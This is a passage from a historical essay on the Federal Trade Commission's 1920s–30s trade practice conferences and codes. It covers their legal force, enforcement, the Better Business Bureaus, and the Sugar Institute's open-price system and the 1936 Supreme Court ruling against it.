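The hickory-handle rule was partly about safety. The conference based it on the finding that unmarked handles had confused the trade, deceived the public and, in many crafts, endangered "life and limb". The rule fitted into Group I because a buyer who cannot tell the grade of a handle may get a worse one than he paid for. The cheese dealers' rule about clean containers went into Group II, as did a film industry rule against breaking the fire regulations at film exchanges, which distributed films to theaters. These are only three rules,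 but they suggest that a safety rule reached Group I when breaking it also misled a buyer. The Commission had authority over unfair competition, and a hazard was not necessarily unfair to a competitor.

Group II made up a much larger share of the rules in the 1920s than it did later. Barn-equipment makers, cheese assemblers, gypsum producers and face-brick makers met between March and June 1929, and the Commission put 33 of their 66 rules in Group I. Half of an industry's announced code might therefore be only its own opinion. Group I eventually made up about 90 percent of a typical code, according to the Temporary National Economic Committee's *Control of Unfair Competitive Practices Through Trade Practice Conference Procedure* (1941), a monograph that the Commission prepared for an official inquiry into concentrated economic power.

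### The millwork conference of May 15, 1928

Millwork is finished woodwork for buildings, such as doors, window frames and moldings. The industry met at the Stevens Hotel in Chicago, with Commissioner Garland Ferguson presiding and Flannery assisting. Representatives of more than 85 percent of the industry, by volume, attended. After Ferguson spoke briefly, the representatives discussed and adopted eighteen resolutions.

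The Commission published the rules on July 19, about nine weeks later. Group I dealt with inducing breach of contract, misbranding, fraud and misrepresentation, secret rebates, and price discrimination. In its annual report, the Federal Trade Commission listed ten subjects for Group II:

1. guarantees against a decline in price
2. anti-dumping
3. the definition of a qualified distributor
4. terms of sale
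5. distribution of price lists
6. arbitration
7. selling without specifications
8. the definition of a qualified manufacturer
9. the principle of a "reasonable differential"
10. uniform contracts

The Group I subjects could have come from almost any industry's code. The Group II subjects related more closely to the everyday business of selling doors and windows, and several concerned price.

The Commission revised the code during its general revision of trade practice rules in 1930 and 1931. A trade journal printed the result under the title *Federal Trade Commission Re-Words and Re-Groups Trade Practice Rules of Millwork Industry*. The Commission reworded the first five rules in Group I. It now declined to approve or accept rules 6 and 7 from that group and rules 8, 9, 14, 16 and 17 from Group II.

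Rule 10 defined a qualified wholesale distributor, the third of the ten Group II subjects. If the other subjects also followed the order of the rules, the five the Commission refused were guarantees against price declines, anti-dumping, selling without specifications, the reasonable differential and uniform contracts. The published code had apparently contained seventeen rules. Ten remained, and the Commission had rewritten at least six of them.

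The new rule 4, on secret rebates, shows the Commission's more cautious drafting. A secret rebate was now an unfair trade practice only if a firm gave it with the intent and effect of injuring a competitor, and only if it might also substantially lessen competition, tend to create a monopoly or unreasonably restrain trade. A mill that quietly took 5 percent off one builder's order would not break the rule by that alone. As recently as June 1929, the Commission had approved a fertilizer rule under which secret rebates were unfair in any form, regardless of their effect.

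Rule 5 prohibited price discrimination in much the same terms as section 2 of the Clayton Act, so it added little to what a millwork firm could learn from the statute. The rule made exceptions for differences in grade, quality, quantity and the cost of selling or transport, and for a lower price offered in good faith to meet competition.

Rules like these were safer for the Commission to approve because they stayed close to existing law. They were also less useful to manufacturers, who still had to guess whether a court would think a particular discount lessened competition. Businesses had wanted government guidance since 1914 so they could avoid such guesses.

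The Commission also directed anyone quoting trade practice rules to follow the wording, grouping, numbering and lettering of its official statement. The revised Group II rules were lettered instead of numbered, starting with Rule A. This made it harder to pass off an industry's opinion as a rule the government would enforce.

### The number of conferences

Conferences were rare until the Commission had a division for them. In its 1929 report, the Federal Trade Commission gave an average of two or three a year for the seven years before 1926 and sixteen a year afterwards. The annual reports give these figures for individual years:

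| Year ending June 30 | Conferences |
|---|---|
| 1925 | 5 |
| 1927 | 4 |
| 1928 | 14 |
| 1929 | 31 |

The figure for 1928 is slightly too high because it includes the July 1928 cottonseed-oil conference, which the Commission counted again the next year. The pace was still rising at the end of the period, with seven conferences in May 1929 and eight in June. The Commission enlarged the division's staff to keep up, and in September 1929 it published a pamphlet of the rules from 56 conferences.

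March (1934) said in *Address by Col. Charles H. March* that about 150 conferences had produced between 1,500 and 2,000 approved rules by December 1934, an average of 10 to 13 per conference. March, a member of the Commission, told wholesale druggists that many of the rules were technical, while others were similar across industries. Nearly every trade, for example, had some version of the rule against misrepresentation.

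By 1940 conferences were an established routine and their total had passed 200, but the Commission was holding them less often than in the late 1920s. Its totals imply roughly seventeen conferences a year between mid-1929 and the end of 1934, and perhaps ten a year after that, compared with 31 in 1928–29 alone. These figures do not support the Commission's description, in its monograph for the Temporary National Economic Committee, of the use of conferences as "steadily increasing" since 1918 and 1919.

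### Who took part

The Commission usually measured attendance by volume of business, as the Division of Simplified Practice did with its acceptances. The gypsum conference included 98 percent of its industry by tonnage, and the fertilizer conference about 75 percent. A high percentage did not require many companies. Ten thread companies accounted for an estimated 90 percent of the country's darning cotton. Only thirteen companies sent delegates to the barn-equipment conference. By contrast, 222 firms adopted the western rules for butter, eggs, cheese and poultry.

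The attendance lists in the 1925 report consist largely of company presidents, owners and sales managers, but some conferences also included buyers or other outsiders. The hickory-handle makers' conference was open to distributors, toolmakers, railroads, public utilities and government departments, all of which bought handles in quantity. When manufacturers of woven furniture met in February 1927, they asked the Commission to bring in retail dealers, and it did. Two federal agencies, the Civil Service Commission and the Bureau of Efficiency, sent representatives to the conference of correspondence schools, which had been exaggerating students' job prospects.

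The annual reports list no consumers' organization or labor union among the participants in any of these conferences, though some of the rules affected workers directly. The waxed-paper and gypsum codes both had Group I rules against enticing away employees, and it is harder to get a raise when competitors may not approach you. Producers, distributors and theater owners adopted the film industry's rules on the treatment of extras and child performers at a conference.

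Consumers depended on the commissioners to look after their interests. In 1929 the Commission saw little difficulty in this, since it held that the legitimate interests of business were "in perfect harmony" with those of the public. The hog-serum case suggests that the task was harder than the Commission thought. Both sides of the Commission claimed to be protecting farmers, but they disagreed about whether the manufacturers' gifts and rebates made serum more expensive for them. Farmers could have given useful evidence about what they paid, but the Commission's list of those present in Omaha includes only serum companies.

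The 1940 procedure gave outsiders more chance to influence the rules. After an industry conference, the Commission drafted the rules, made the draft available to everyone concerned and held a public hearing. Anyone the rules affected, inside or outside the industry, could object or propose changes. The 1929 account includes no such stage. The resolutions went from the conference to the division and then to the commissioners, and an outsider's best opportunity to object was to attend the conference, as the copper-plate engravers had done.

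In the 1920s the Commission already inquired into the public interest before it called a conference, invited the whole industry, and rejected rules that it thought harmful or illegal. By 1940 it also kept a transcript of the conference and published the final rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which began in 1936. It sent every member of the industry a copy of the rules and an acceptance form, and it printed a note above each group of rules explaining its legal status. According to the note above Group II, failing to observe a rule was not in itself a violation of law, but the Commission could still act if the departure amounted to unfair competition.

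## The legal force of the codes and how they were enforced

An industry's code did not become law when the Federal Trade Commission approved it. The Commission could not fine a firm or bring a case against it merely for breaking a rule. It had to show that the firm had broken a statute, usually by using an unfair method of competition under section 5. A Group I rule therefore described conduct that the Commission believed it could prove illegal, but a court might disagree.

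For the same reason, signing a code made little legal difference. Freer (1936), a member of the Commission, told makers of toilet goods that what mattered was whether the firm was in interstate commerce. Courts at the time read that phrase narrowly. The Commission ordered a bakery to stop giving away a loaf of bread with each one it sold, but an appeals court reversed the order in 1920 because the trade was not interstate (Winerman and Kovacic).

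### From complaint to court order

Suppose that in 1929 a mill sold pine doors as oak, contrary to the millwork industry's rule on misbranding. A competitor or customer could report the mill by letter or in person, and the Commission would keep the informant's name secret. Its staff would investigate and hear the mill's side. If the offense was minor, the mill could sign a stipulation agreeing to stop, which usually ended the matter. The Commission had tried settling deception cases this way in February 1923, at Nelson Gaskill's urging, but abandoned the practice that October after three of the five commissioners opposed it.

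If the mill refused to settle, the Commission could issue a formal complaint setting out the charges. The mill could answer the charges, call its own witnesses and cross-examine the Commission's. The commissioners, who had brought the charges, then decided whether the mill was guilty. If so, they ordered it to "cease and desist". Freer described the process as "injunctive or preventive, not punitive". The mill had to label its doors honestly from then on, but it paid no penalty for those it had already sold.

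The mill could ask a federal court of appeals to review the order. If it ignored the order, it risked punishment for contempt only after a court had also told it to obey. It could therefore break the rule and then the Commission's order, and pay only its lawyers' fees.

The commissioners knew this was a weakness. In 1919 one of them, Victor Murdock, asked Congress for the power to seek civil penalties from firms that violated orders. Congress did not grant it until 1938. From then on, an order became final after 60 days unless the firm appealed, and each later violation could bring a penalty of up to $5,000 (MacIntyre and Volhard, *The Federal Trade Commission*, 1970).

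Freer reported that the Commission had seldom needed the courts to discipline firms for disregarding its orders. This is some evidence that firms obeyed them, but the Commission would also have seldom gone to court if it rarely checked, and it had few people to check. Winerman and Kovacic put its staff in 1924 at 309, including 30 economists, 29 accountants and 90 lawyers, only 35 of them in the litigating office. In 1922, seven major cases occupied 21 of its 28 trial lawyers.

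A breach of a Group II rule would not normally have got even this far. The millwork code's Group II rules covered arbitration, among other subjects, but a mill that refused to arbitrate a customer's complaint broke no law. The Commission could act only if the mill also violated section 5, for example by falsely advertising that it arbitrated every dispute. The Commission would then charge the mill with false advertising and would hardly need the rule to do so.

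Freer thought that Group II rules still carried "an important moral weight". In its monograph for the Temporary National Economic Committee, the Commission explained that firms were usually glad to follow these rules once the Commission had accepted them, because acceptance assured firms that they could lawfully cooperate. That seems plausible for a rule such as the one encouraging all business offices in an industry to close at weekends, since each firm might want the time off but hesitate to close while its rivals stayed open.

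The same explanation works less well for safety measures that cost a firm money regardless of what its rivals do. The monograph lists "compliance with safety requirements" among the subjects of Group II rules, so the Commission would usually not have acted against a manufacturer that skipped an expensive precaution.

### The courts' control over what was unfair

The Supreme Court had the final say on which practices were unfair, and it ruled against the Commission as early as 1920, in the *Gratz* case about steel ties for cotton bales. The Commission had found that the seller made its customers buy bagging along with the ties. The seller was the agent for a firm with 75 percent of a regional market, and customers were often unable to get ties elsewhere. But the Court disregarded that evidence because the Commission's formal complaint had not mentioned market share. Justice James McReynolds,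 who had opposed creating a commission when he was Attorney General, wrote for the majority of seven, and Louis Brandeis, who had pressed for one, dissented.

Because *Gratz* confined section 5 to practices the law already condemned, an industry could not create a new offense by voting for it at a conference. In 1936 Freer still used the language of *Gratz* to explain to manufacturers what could go into Group I.

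The Court also questioned the Commission's handling of facts. The statute made the Commission's findings binding on the courts if evidence supported them. But in a 1923 case about the Curtis Publishing Company's contracts with its distributors, the Court found the Commission's report so thin that it examined the evidence and decided the matter itself. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, joined by Brandeis, wrote a separate opinion stressing that Congress had meant the Commission to find the facts.

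The Commission had a stronger legal position on misleading labels. Herrine's *The Folklore of Unfairness* describes the *Winsted Hosiery* case, in which the Court agreed that it was unfair to sell goods as "Merino" when they contained as little as ten percent wool. Brandeis wrote that the Commission could act even if every firm in the trade used the same misleading label, because an honest manufacturer might otherwise have to copy the others to stay in business. This mattered to conferences on product names because a firm could not defend a deceptive name by showing that it was customary.

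The *Raladam* decision of 1931 made deception cases harder for the Commission to win. The Commission had acted against a company for misrepresenting what its obesity cure could do, and had stated without evidence that the claims harmed competitors. The Court ruled that an unfair trade method was not necessarily an unfair method of competition, and that the Commission had to show injury to competition, not just to customers. A Group I rule against false advertising was therefore harder to enforce, because the Commission might also have to prove that honest firms had suffered.

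Congress removed this requirement in 1938 with the Wheeler-Lea Act, which added "unfair or deceptive acts and practices" to section 5 and made the Commission's orders easier to enforce. Herrine notes that public alarm over the side effects of two drugs helped the bill's supporters. By then the Commission had been holding conferences and submittals for almost twenty years.

### Reports from competitors and the Better Business Bureaus

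The Commission had so few investigators that it depended on businesses to report one another. Some codes provided for a trade practice committee, which told the Commission how well the industry was following its rules but had no governmental powers. Other groups worked outside the codes, such as the paint and varnish makers' "Unfair Competition Bureau", which submitted complaints to the Commission in the early 1920s. For a time, the commissioners believed they had to open a formal case whenever they had reason to think that a firm had broken the law and that a case would serve the public interest. This gave persistent complainants considerable influence over the Commission's workload.

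Competitors could be very good informants. A varnish maker can analyze a rival's varnish, while a customer may never learn what was in the can. But competitors mainly report practices that lose them sales, and they have much less reason to report a practice that profits the whole industry.

The Better Business Bureaus, nonprofit organizations that investigated misleading advertising and fraud, ran the largest system of private policing. Balleisen (2009), in *Private Cops on the Fraud Beat*, traces them to the "vigilance committees" that advertising clubs set up from 1910. By the mid-1920s, 43 local bureaus together spent nearly $1 million a year, most of it from large companies' subscriptions. The Federal Trade Commission's budget in 1930 was about $1.5 million, which also had to cover antitrust. The bureaus also helped write some of the rules. In the later 1920s their national organization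 worked with the Commission to convene conferences on trade names for furs, clothing, furniture and other goods.

Most bureaus paid shoppers to check whether the goods in stores, and what the sales staff said about them, matched the advertisements. When a bureau found a problem at an established firm, it first approached the firm privately. If the firm would not cooperate, the bureau could publicize the firm's conduct, and as a last resort it went to prosecutors. Only one or two of every hundred complaints that the bureaus judged justified reached prosecutors. In 1928 the Kansas City bureau reported that it had secured changes in 670 inaccurate advertisements, more than the number of cases the Commission had brought nationwide in the four years from March 1921. This comparison makes the bureau look more productive than it was, since a phone call about an advertisement takes much less work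 than a trial.

The bureaus had advantages over the Commission. They could act within days, and newspapers gave them free space and turned away advertisements they distrusted. Stores tended to see them as friends. The worst offenders could also face prosecution under criminal fraud laws. The National Association of Credit Men, an allied group that pursued people who obtained goods on credit by fraud, had won more than 734 convictions by June 1929 in cases begun since 1925.

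It is much less clear that fraud declined. The credit men reported a 32 percent fall in the cases their members referred between 1925 and 1928, but members may have referred fewer of the frauds they found. The Better Business Bureaus cited a study of two fraudulent stock promotions in which a disproportionate number of the victims lived in places without a bureau. This is better evidence because it compares places with and without a bureau, but it covers only two promotions. Balleisen finds that neither the organizations nor law-enforcement officials ever estimated a fall in annual losses from fraud during the 1920s. Swindlers printed their own financial papers when newspapers turned them away, and often moved to another town when a bureau exposed them.

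The bureaus also spared some of the people who paid for them. They challenged a few large companies, including Macy's and Firestone, but spent most of their effort on outright swindlers and small firms. During the stock boom, they did not warn investors that leading banks were using deceit to sell risky Latin American bonds and were manipulating stock prices. In 1927, an employee of the New York bureau told a reporter he had doubts about the new investment trusts, and his manager publicly disowned the remarks the next day. In 1930, the same bureau put Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, on its advisory board. He later went to prison for financial misconduct at his brokerage firm.

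The credit men gave disproportionate attention to Syrian and eastern European Jewish merchants. Some of the bureaus' loudest critics were stock swindlers, but Balleisen thinks they were right that the bureaus were generally suspicious of outsiders. He thinks the bureaus failed to scrutinize their backers because they sincerely believed such people were respectable. This bias is probably harder to correct than corruption, because nobody involved thinks they are doing anything wrong.

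Wall Street helped found the New York bureau partly to head off a state law that would have given officials power over the sale of securities. The bureaus wanted tougher criminal penalties for fraud, but they opposed letting a government agency license brokers or examine new stock issues. So they were strict about dishonesty by non-subscribers but much less willing to accept outside inspection of their own subscribers.

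### Evidence that firms followed the codes

Freer told the toilet-goods makers that "an overwhelming majority" of firms had observed the rules from nearly 200 conferences, but he gave no figures. The Commission's monograph also described adherence as "general" and cited letters from businesses as support. One correspondent in the cotton industry wrote that the rules "seem to be functioning perfectly", then made the weaker claim that they had eliminated "some of the most flagrant violations". People who write to thank an agency are also unlikely to be typical of those it regulates.

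The Commission also claimed that conferences saved a great deal of litigation. Freer said that they accomplished "by wholesale" what would otherwise take many separate trials. Conferences were certainly cheap, but they did not prevent a trial for every company that accepted the rules. The Commission brought about 137 cases a year in the early 1920s. At that rate, it would have needed almost seven years to bring one against each of the 938 manufacturers that had accepted the furniture rules by July 1927, and it would never have tried to do so.

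The conference may have been more useful in stopping misleading descriptions that the Commission would otherwise have left alone. To find out, we would need to know how many of the 938 firms had been misdescribing their furniture beforehand and how many of those stopped. Some had presumably been honest all along. The signatures show how many firms accepted the rules, but not how many followed them.

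The Commerce Department measured adherence to its lists of sizes. A comparable measure for the Commission's codes would have required buying a sample of goods and checking them against their labels. The closest figure comes from the Better Business Bureaus, which cited an error rate of 2 percent in St. Louis retail advertising by the mid-1930s. This is encouraging, but it covers one city, comes from an interested party and is weak evidence of compliance with any particular code.

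The conferences may have changed behavior at first. The Commission argued in its monograph that many firms wanted to give up unfair practices but could not afford to do so alone, so a rule that took effect for everyone on the same day let them stop together. The fixed dates in simplified practice had the same purpose. But firms had more reason to return to false labels than to odd sizes of brick. A furniture maker that went back to false labels might gain even more than before, because buyers had begun to trust labels. Deterring such a firm required a good chance of detection and a substantial penalty, and before 1938 the Commission could provide little of either.

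### Judgments of the Commission

Critics have long accused the Commission of spending its time on trifles, and its orders give them some support. Herrine cites one scholar's count that 427 of its 846 orders up to 1928 concerned misrepresentation, and another's that 91 percent of its orders in 1931 concerned deception. Many of these cases involved small labeling inaccuracies, such as misstatements of a product's exact composition, which competitors cared about more than consumers did. Such cases were also easy to prove and did not require the commissioners to agree about antitrust.

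In 1969, a group of young lawyers working with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published a scathing report that accused the Commission of colluding with big business. A committee of the American Bar Association followed with a report that was nearly as harsh. Nader's group was mainly criticizing the Commission of its own day, so its report is weak evidence about the 1920s. But Herrine finds that even after the Commission gained new powers in 1938, its pattern of enforcement stayed the same for about twenty years.

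Winerman and Kovacic take a more favorable view of the Commission's work from 1921 to 1925. They argue that earlier studies were too harsh and that later writers exaggerated those studies' criticisms. Besides its cases against U.S. Steel and the largest film company, the Commission challenged RCA and the major oil companies. Winerman and Kovacic also credit the Commission with creating a national consumer protection program, which hardly anyone had expected in 1914. Under the older common law, a business usually had no remedy when a competitor deceived customers, so even a routine labeling case could fill a gap.

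Kovacic was a member of the Commission when the article appeared, and Winerman was his adviser, so they may have been inclined to sympathize with their predecessors. But they are frank about the Commission's failures, which they blame on poorly explained orders and an overambitious agenda as well as on hostile judges.

Looking at lawyers as well as cases helps reconcile the two views. An agency can issue dozens of orders about hosiery and varnish while most of its trial lawyers are busy with a few giant companies, as they were in 1922. By that measure, the charge of triviality seems overstated for the early 1920s, though it may fit the following years better. The favorable reassessment covers only the years up to 1925, a year before the Commission set up its conference division, and most of the codes came later.

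## How a code could restrain price competition

Trade practice codes dealt largely with deception, but many also had rules about price. Bans on secret rebates, departures from posted prices and selling below cost posed the greatest risk to buyers. Honest firms had good reason to complain about each of these practices, so an official could not tell from the wording alone whether an industry wanted fair dealing, higher prices or, as was sometimes the case, both.

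### Secret discounts and posted prices

A secret rebate is a discount known only to the seller and the customer who gets it. If a sugar refiner gives one to a large grocery chain, a small competing shop pays more for sugar and never learns why it cannot match the chain's price. Secrecy can also hurt sellers, who cannot check a customer's claim that a rival has offered less. Publishing every discount would help with both problems.

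It would also change what a firm gains by cutting its price. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units a month at a margin (price less cost) of 10 and is considering cutting its price by 3.

| The firm's choice | Margin | Units sold | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cut by 3 in secret and win customers from rivals | 7 | 1,600 | 11,200 |
| Cut by 3 openly, with every rival matching the cut | 7 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

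The secret cut raises the firm's profit by 1,200, and the open cut lowers it by 3,000. A rule that makes all discounts public therefore removes the firm's reason to cut, even if nobody has agreed on a price. Rivals do not have to threaten anyone, since they would match the cut anyway to keep their customers.

These figures assume that rivals respond at once and that the lower price brings no new buyers into the market. If either assumption fails, an open price cut may still be profitable. At a margin of 7, the firm needs to sell about 1,430 units to earn its original 10,000, and a small mill with thousands of competitors might sell that many before anyone noticed. The rule is therefore most dangerous in an industry with a few large firms and a standardized product.

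A code may discourage secret discounts by shortening the time they stay hidden, even if it does not expose every one. If rivals discover a cut and match it, each month of matched prices costs the firm that made the cut as much as it gained in two and a half months of secrecy.

A firm that publishes its prices can still bargain, unless its industry's code also bans selling at any other price. Under such a ban, a refiner with a full warehouse could not sell one load at a discount without first announcing the lower price to every customer and competitor. This can restrain competition because prices often start to fall through haggling, though supporters could fairly reply that a posted price means little if the seller lowers it for anyone who haggles.

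### Selling below cost

Some of the support for bans on selling below cost was sincere, because many firms did not know their own costs. Schneiberg and Berk (2010), in *From Categorical Imperative to Learning by Categories*, describe experiments in which trade associations asked members to estimate the cost of the same standard product. The estimates varied by 60 percent in metal casting, 139 percent in printing and 250 percent in drugs, far more than the participants could attribute to differences in efficiency.

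Edward Hurley, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who wrote to the printers, complained about manufacturers that made six products, lost money on three and claimed those three helped cover the overhead. If one of the three was a small competitor's only product, the larger company's bad bookkeeping could put that competitor out of business.

But a ban on selling below cost needs a definition of cost. Suppose a job costs an efficient printer $80 and a slow one $120, and their association publishes an average of $100. If each printer only has to cover its own cost, the efficient one can offer the job for $85. If both have to cover the average, the customer pays at least $100.

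Overhead causes a similar problem. Suppose the efficient printer's $80 consists of $50 for paper, ink and wages and $30 toward rent and machinery. In a slack week, a $60 job leaves the printer $10 better off than no job. Printers called such work "fillers", and the reformers among them thought it lost money. The reformers were right about printers who took fillers all year and never covered the rent, but not about a printer with an idle press and no better offer. A ban on selling below full cost would deprive buyers of the low prices they normally get in a slump.

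The Commission avoided most of this difficulty by rewriting the grocers' rule to cover only sales that were intended to injure a competitor and that reduced competition.

### The sugar refiners' code

At the end of 1927, the country's cane sugar refiners founded the Sugar Institute, a trade association built around open prices. As Genesove and Mullin (1999) explain in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, the refiners had far more capacity than they could use. European beet sugar production had revived after the war, governments around the world subsidized beet growing, and Americans had taken up a "slimness craze".

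Three of the fifteen refiners produced nearly 60 percent of the output. They still competed fiercely, mostly through secret concessions to selected customers, because one firm's sugar was much like another's. In the 1880s, refiners had responded to similar competition by merging 80 percent of the industry's capacity. Antitrust law, especially the government's 1910 monopolization suit against the largest refiner, had since ruled out another such merger.

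In June 1927 the lawyer Wilbur Cummings met the presidents of five refining companies to plan an association. After a second meeting, he took the proposal to officials at the Commerce and Justice Departments and the Federal Trade Commission. William Donovan, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust work, said he had no objection but warned that the Department might still prosecute. The refiners met in New York in mid-December and drafted a code of ethics. They changed it slightly after consulting the Attorney General's office and adopted it on January 7, 1928. Of the fifteen companies, only California and Hawaiian declined to help found the Institute.

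The code began with the principle that "all discriminations between customers should be abolished". Refiners were to announce their prices and terms publicly and follow them in every sale. They were also to stop giving quantity discounts, so that Coca-Cola would pay the same price as a local grocer. The refiners justified this by pointing out that they got no discount for buying raw sugar in bulk. That argument is weak, because one carload may still cost less to sell and ship than fifty small orders. The Commission's revised millwork rule on price discrimination made an exception for differences in quantity.

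Much of the code dealt with hidden discounts. A broker who also owned a warehouse could store a customer's sugar for free, so the refiners agreed not to use brokers with an interest in sugar warehouses. Refiners could also hide discounts in contracts. When a refiner announced a price increase, customers could still buy at the old price until the next day and take delivery over the following weeks. A refiner could favor a customer by letting it collect sugar at the old price for months. The Institute therefore tried to limit contracts to thirty days and to have refiners make their customers take the sugar on time.

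In one clause, the refiners came close to stating the arithmetic in the table above. They reasoned that if a concession was not secret, every customer would demand it, and the firm would have to give it to all or none. If it went to everyone, it should "frankly take the form of a price reduction". They presented this as fairness between customers, and it was fair to small grocers. The same reasoning explains why a refiner would seldom find an open concession worth making.

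### Enforcement and prices

The Institute had little power over its members. The directors, who represented the member firms, could expel a company only by a two-thirds vote of those present. When someone proposed that every refiner should submit whatever reports the Institute demanded, Arbuckle Brothers of Brooklyn refused, and the final rule allowed each firm to reject any reporting plan. The Institute relied instead on private investigations and on audits of the companies that bought or handled sugar, and it often blacklisted those companies.

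Statistics also helped refiners detect secret discounts. The Institute's staff added up the refiners' weekly production, deliveries and stocks, and sent the totals to members. McCahan, a Philadelphia refiner, had 3.6 percent of the cane-refining market in 1927. If its share of deliveries had dropped to 3 percent while the total held steady, its managers might well have suspected that someone was offering their customers a secret discount. Individual sales figures would have been more useful than totals for identifying who it was, but the largest firms were the least willing to share sales information, and the Institute circulated sales statistics only for a short time. The Supreme Court had looked more favorably in 1925 on statistics that masked individual firms' figures, but even totals could help an industry detect price cuts.

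Much of what we know about the Institute's meetings comes from the notes of Louis Place, McCahan's vice president and one of the Institute's directors. The surviving notes run from January 1929 to July 1930. Place wrote them for about six colleagues at his own firm, so he had little reason to disguise what the refiners were doing, though he had strong opinions about how the Institute should work. Genesove and Mullin read the notes alongside his letters and testimony from the later trial. They also used the notes in a second study, *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), to examine how the refiners dealt with suspected cheating.

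Genesove and Mullin's "Rules, Communication, and Collusion" (2001) finds that the Sugar Institute, a trade association of refiners, raised prices without fixing them or setting production quotas. It did so by making business practices uniform, which made price cuts easier to see. At their meetings, members interpreted and adapted the rules, explained actions that others might mistake for cheating, and tried to establish whether anyone had cheated. Some refiners cheated, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent, partly because of their contracts with selling agents.

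This is surprising if one assumes that only the threat of a price war stops colluding firms from undercutting each other. A refiner that lost customers could ask its rivals why at the next meeting before cutting its own price. These talks probably prevented some price wars that would have started with a misunderstanding.

Within a year the Institute had doubled the industry's Lerner index, which is the gap between price and marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) as a share of the price. The index can double without an obvious change in the price shoppers pay. If sugar sells for 100 and one more unit costs 95 to produce, the index is 0.05. Refiners can double it by raising the price to about 105.6. Customers then pay less than 6 percent more, but the refiner's margin on each unit more than doubles. The timing alone does not prove that the code caused the increase, but the evidence from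 inside the Institute makes other explanations less likely.

Refiners also used the statistics for ordinary management. In 1931 Place argued that McCahan was not keeping too much sugar in Illinois, because the company made 16.5 percent of the sales there and held only 8.9 percent of the stocks. He could not have made that comparison before the Institute, since nobody published figures by state. Genesove and Mullin think the refiners' main purpose was collusion, but allow that better information may also have made the firms more efficient.

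Sugar refining was unusually well suited to collusion. There were few refiners, their product hardly varied, and they already announced prices in advance. Even so, they did not control the whole supply. Dozens of small companies made beet sugar, which accounted for about 14 percent of American consumption. None of them had much reason to join the Institute, since they could sell at the higher price without accepting its restrictions. A code with the same rules would probably have had less effect on prices in an industry of several hundred firms.

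### The Supreme Court's decision

The Justice Department sued the Institute in March 1931, three years after the refiners had adopted their code. Donovan's answer had given the refiners no more protection than Hurley's letter had given the printers, although Donovan, unlike Hurley, had told them it would not protect them. The trial court ruled against the refiners in 1934. It prohibited 45 activities but denied the government's request to dissolve the Institute.

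In *Sugar Institute, Inc. v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court upheld most of that decree. The justices accepted that competitors may work together to end abuses, including abuses that no law forbids, and that doing so is not illegal just because it steadies prices. They did not object to the refiners announcing prices in advance, an old custom in the trade, but found the agreement unlawful because the refiners tried to ensure that nobody departed from the announced price. The Institute's members supplied 70 to 80 percent of the country's refined sugar, and because the product was uniform, they could compete on little except price and terms.

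The Court also objected that the Institute had withheld some of its statistics from customers. It held that refiners should not share figures only with each other if buyers had a legitimate interest in them, but it let each firm keep its confidential business private.

Under the ruling, the firm in the table and its rivals could go on publishing their prices together, but they could not bind one another to stick to them. The firm could again offer one customer a cut of 3 without announcing it first, subject to the Clayton Act's limits on price discrimination. That is better for competition, but it brings back the small shop's complaint that the chain across the street may be paying less.

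On October 19, 1936, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York struck a few provisions from the decree to comply with the ruling. Its *Order on Mandate* left the rest in force.

The refiners had considered reorganizing the Institute to comply with the decision, but they gave up in November. They could still have shared statistics through the trade press, but the figures for individual states disappeared, and the main trade journal went back to publishing estimates of weekly production and deliveries. This suggests that the refiners had valued the exchange at least partly because it helped them police one another.

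### The historians' dispute

Historians disagree about how typical this was. *The origins of the National Recovery Administration* (Himmelberg, 1976) describes a long campaign by business to weaken the federal policy of competition, which succeeded with the compulsory codes of 1933. Himmelberg follows the campaign from Hoover's quarrel with Attorney General Daugherty, through a movement to revise the antitrust laws in the Coolidge years, to the fight over revision during Hoover's presidency. Butler Shaffer's *In Restraint of Trade* (1997) takes a similar view of business leaders' attitudes toward competition between 1918 and 1938. Shaffer argues that many of them wanted protection from it and looked to trade associations, and then to government, to provide it.

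The political record is good evidence of what business leaders wanted from the law, but much weaker evidence of how their associations affected prices in the meantime. If the voluntary codes had already given firms all the control they wanted, firms would have had less reason to spend years campaigning for more. Some may have wanted only legal certainty. Nelson Gaskill's proposal for advance approval, for example, could have helped an association with an honest plan as well as one that hoped to get the Commission to approve a cartel.

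Gerald Berk and Marc Schneiberg start from what associations taught their members about costs. They argue that after repeatedly failing to fix prices, several associations turned to helping firms improve. In 1911 the lawyer Arthur Eddy had New York bridge builders submit their bids to an association and discuss them afterwards, hoping to moderate price cutting. The builders discovered that no two of them calculated costs the same way, and they appointed a committee to work out a common system.

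The printers' association, the United Typothetae, went furthest, designing a monthly worksheet on which a firm could record the costs of each department or even a single press. From 1915 it also published average costs, so that members could see where they were doing worse than others. Printers made discoveries that had nothing to do with charging more. One found that he was losing more than $300 a year on ink, and another learned that some hand-operated machines produced more if he ran them slower.

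Most of this evidence is testimony from people who promoted the systems or were pleased with them, often given at association conventions. Printers who learned nothing from filling in the worksheet were less likely to give speeches about it. Still, the examples are specific enough to show that some firms gained from better accounting.

Estimates of how far the practice spread differ, but in all of them most industries did not take part. In *Varieties in Capitalism, Varieties of Association*, Berk and Schneiberg (2005) studied 344 industries and reported that by 1925 about 30 percent of manufacturing industries had taken part in developing these associations, and about 13 percent had adopted the main features in whole or in part. The 30 percent includes industries that only joined discussions or followed developments. Schneiberg and Berk count just 21 industries, about 6 percent, with fully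 developed systems. In *Deliberative Polyarchy and Developmental Associations*, Berk (2009) puts participation at only 15 percent.

Berk and Schneiberg call the effort "remarkably successful" and compare how industries performed. But as with the brick makers' list, the best-run industries may have been the most likely to take part. A researcher would also have to separate productivity from prices, since the dollar value of each worker's output rises both when a firm makes more goods and when it charges more for them.

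Other historians think the associations had more influence over prices. Phillips's *The Economics and Ideology of American Fair Trade* describes an experiment in "managed competition" that let associations determine prices and allocate markets. The printers are an awkward example for Berk and Schneiberg, because the Federal Trade Commission found in 1923 that the printers' association had repeatedly suggested specific prices.

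Charles Stevenson, an accountant who worked with envelope and box makers, openly defended pricing at an industry's average cost. He argued that efficient firms would earn more than a normal profit, others would have to improve or close, and the average cost would gradually fall. In the printing example above, both firms would charge $100. The efficient printer would earn $20 on the job, and the slow one would lose $20 and have a strong reason to modernize. Stevenson's argument has merit, but ordinary competition would put the same pressure on the slow printer, and the customer might get the job for $85 without waiting for the average to fall.

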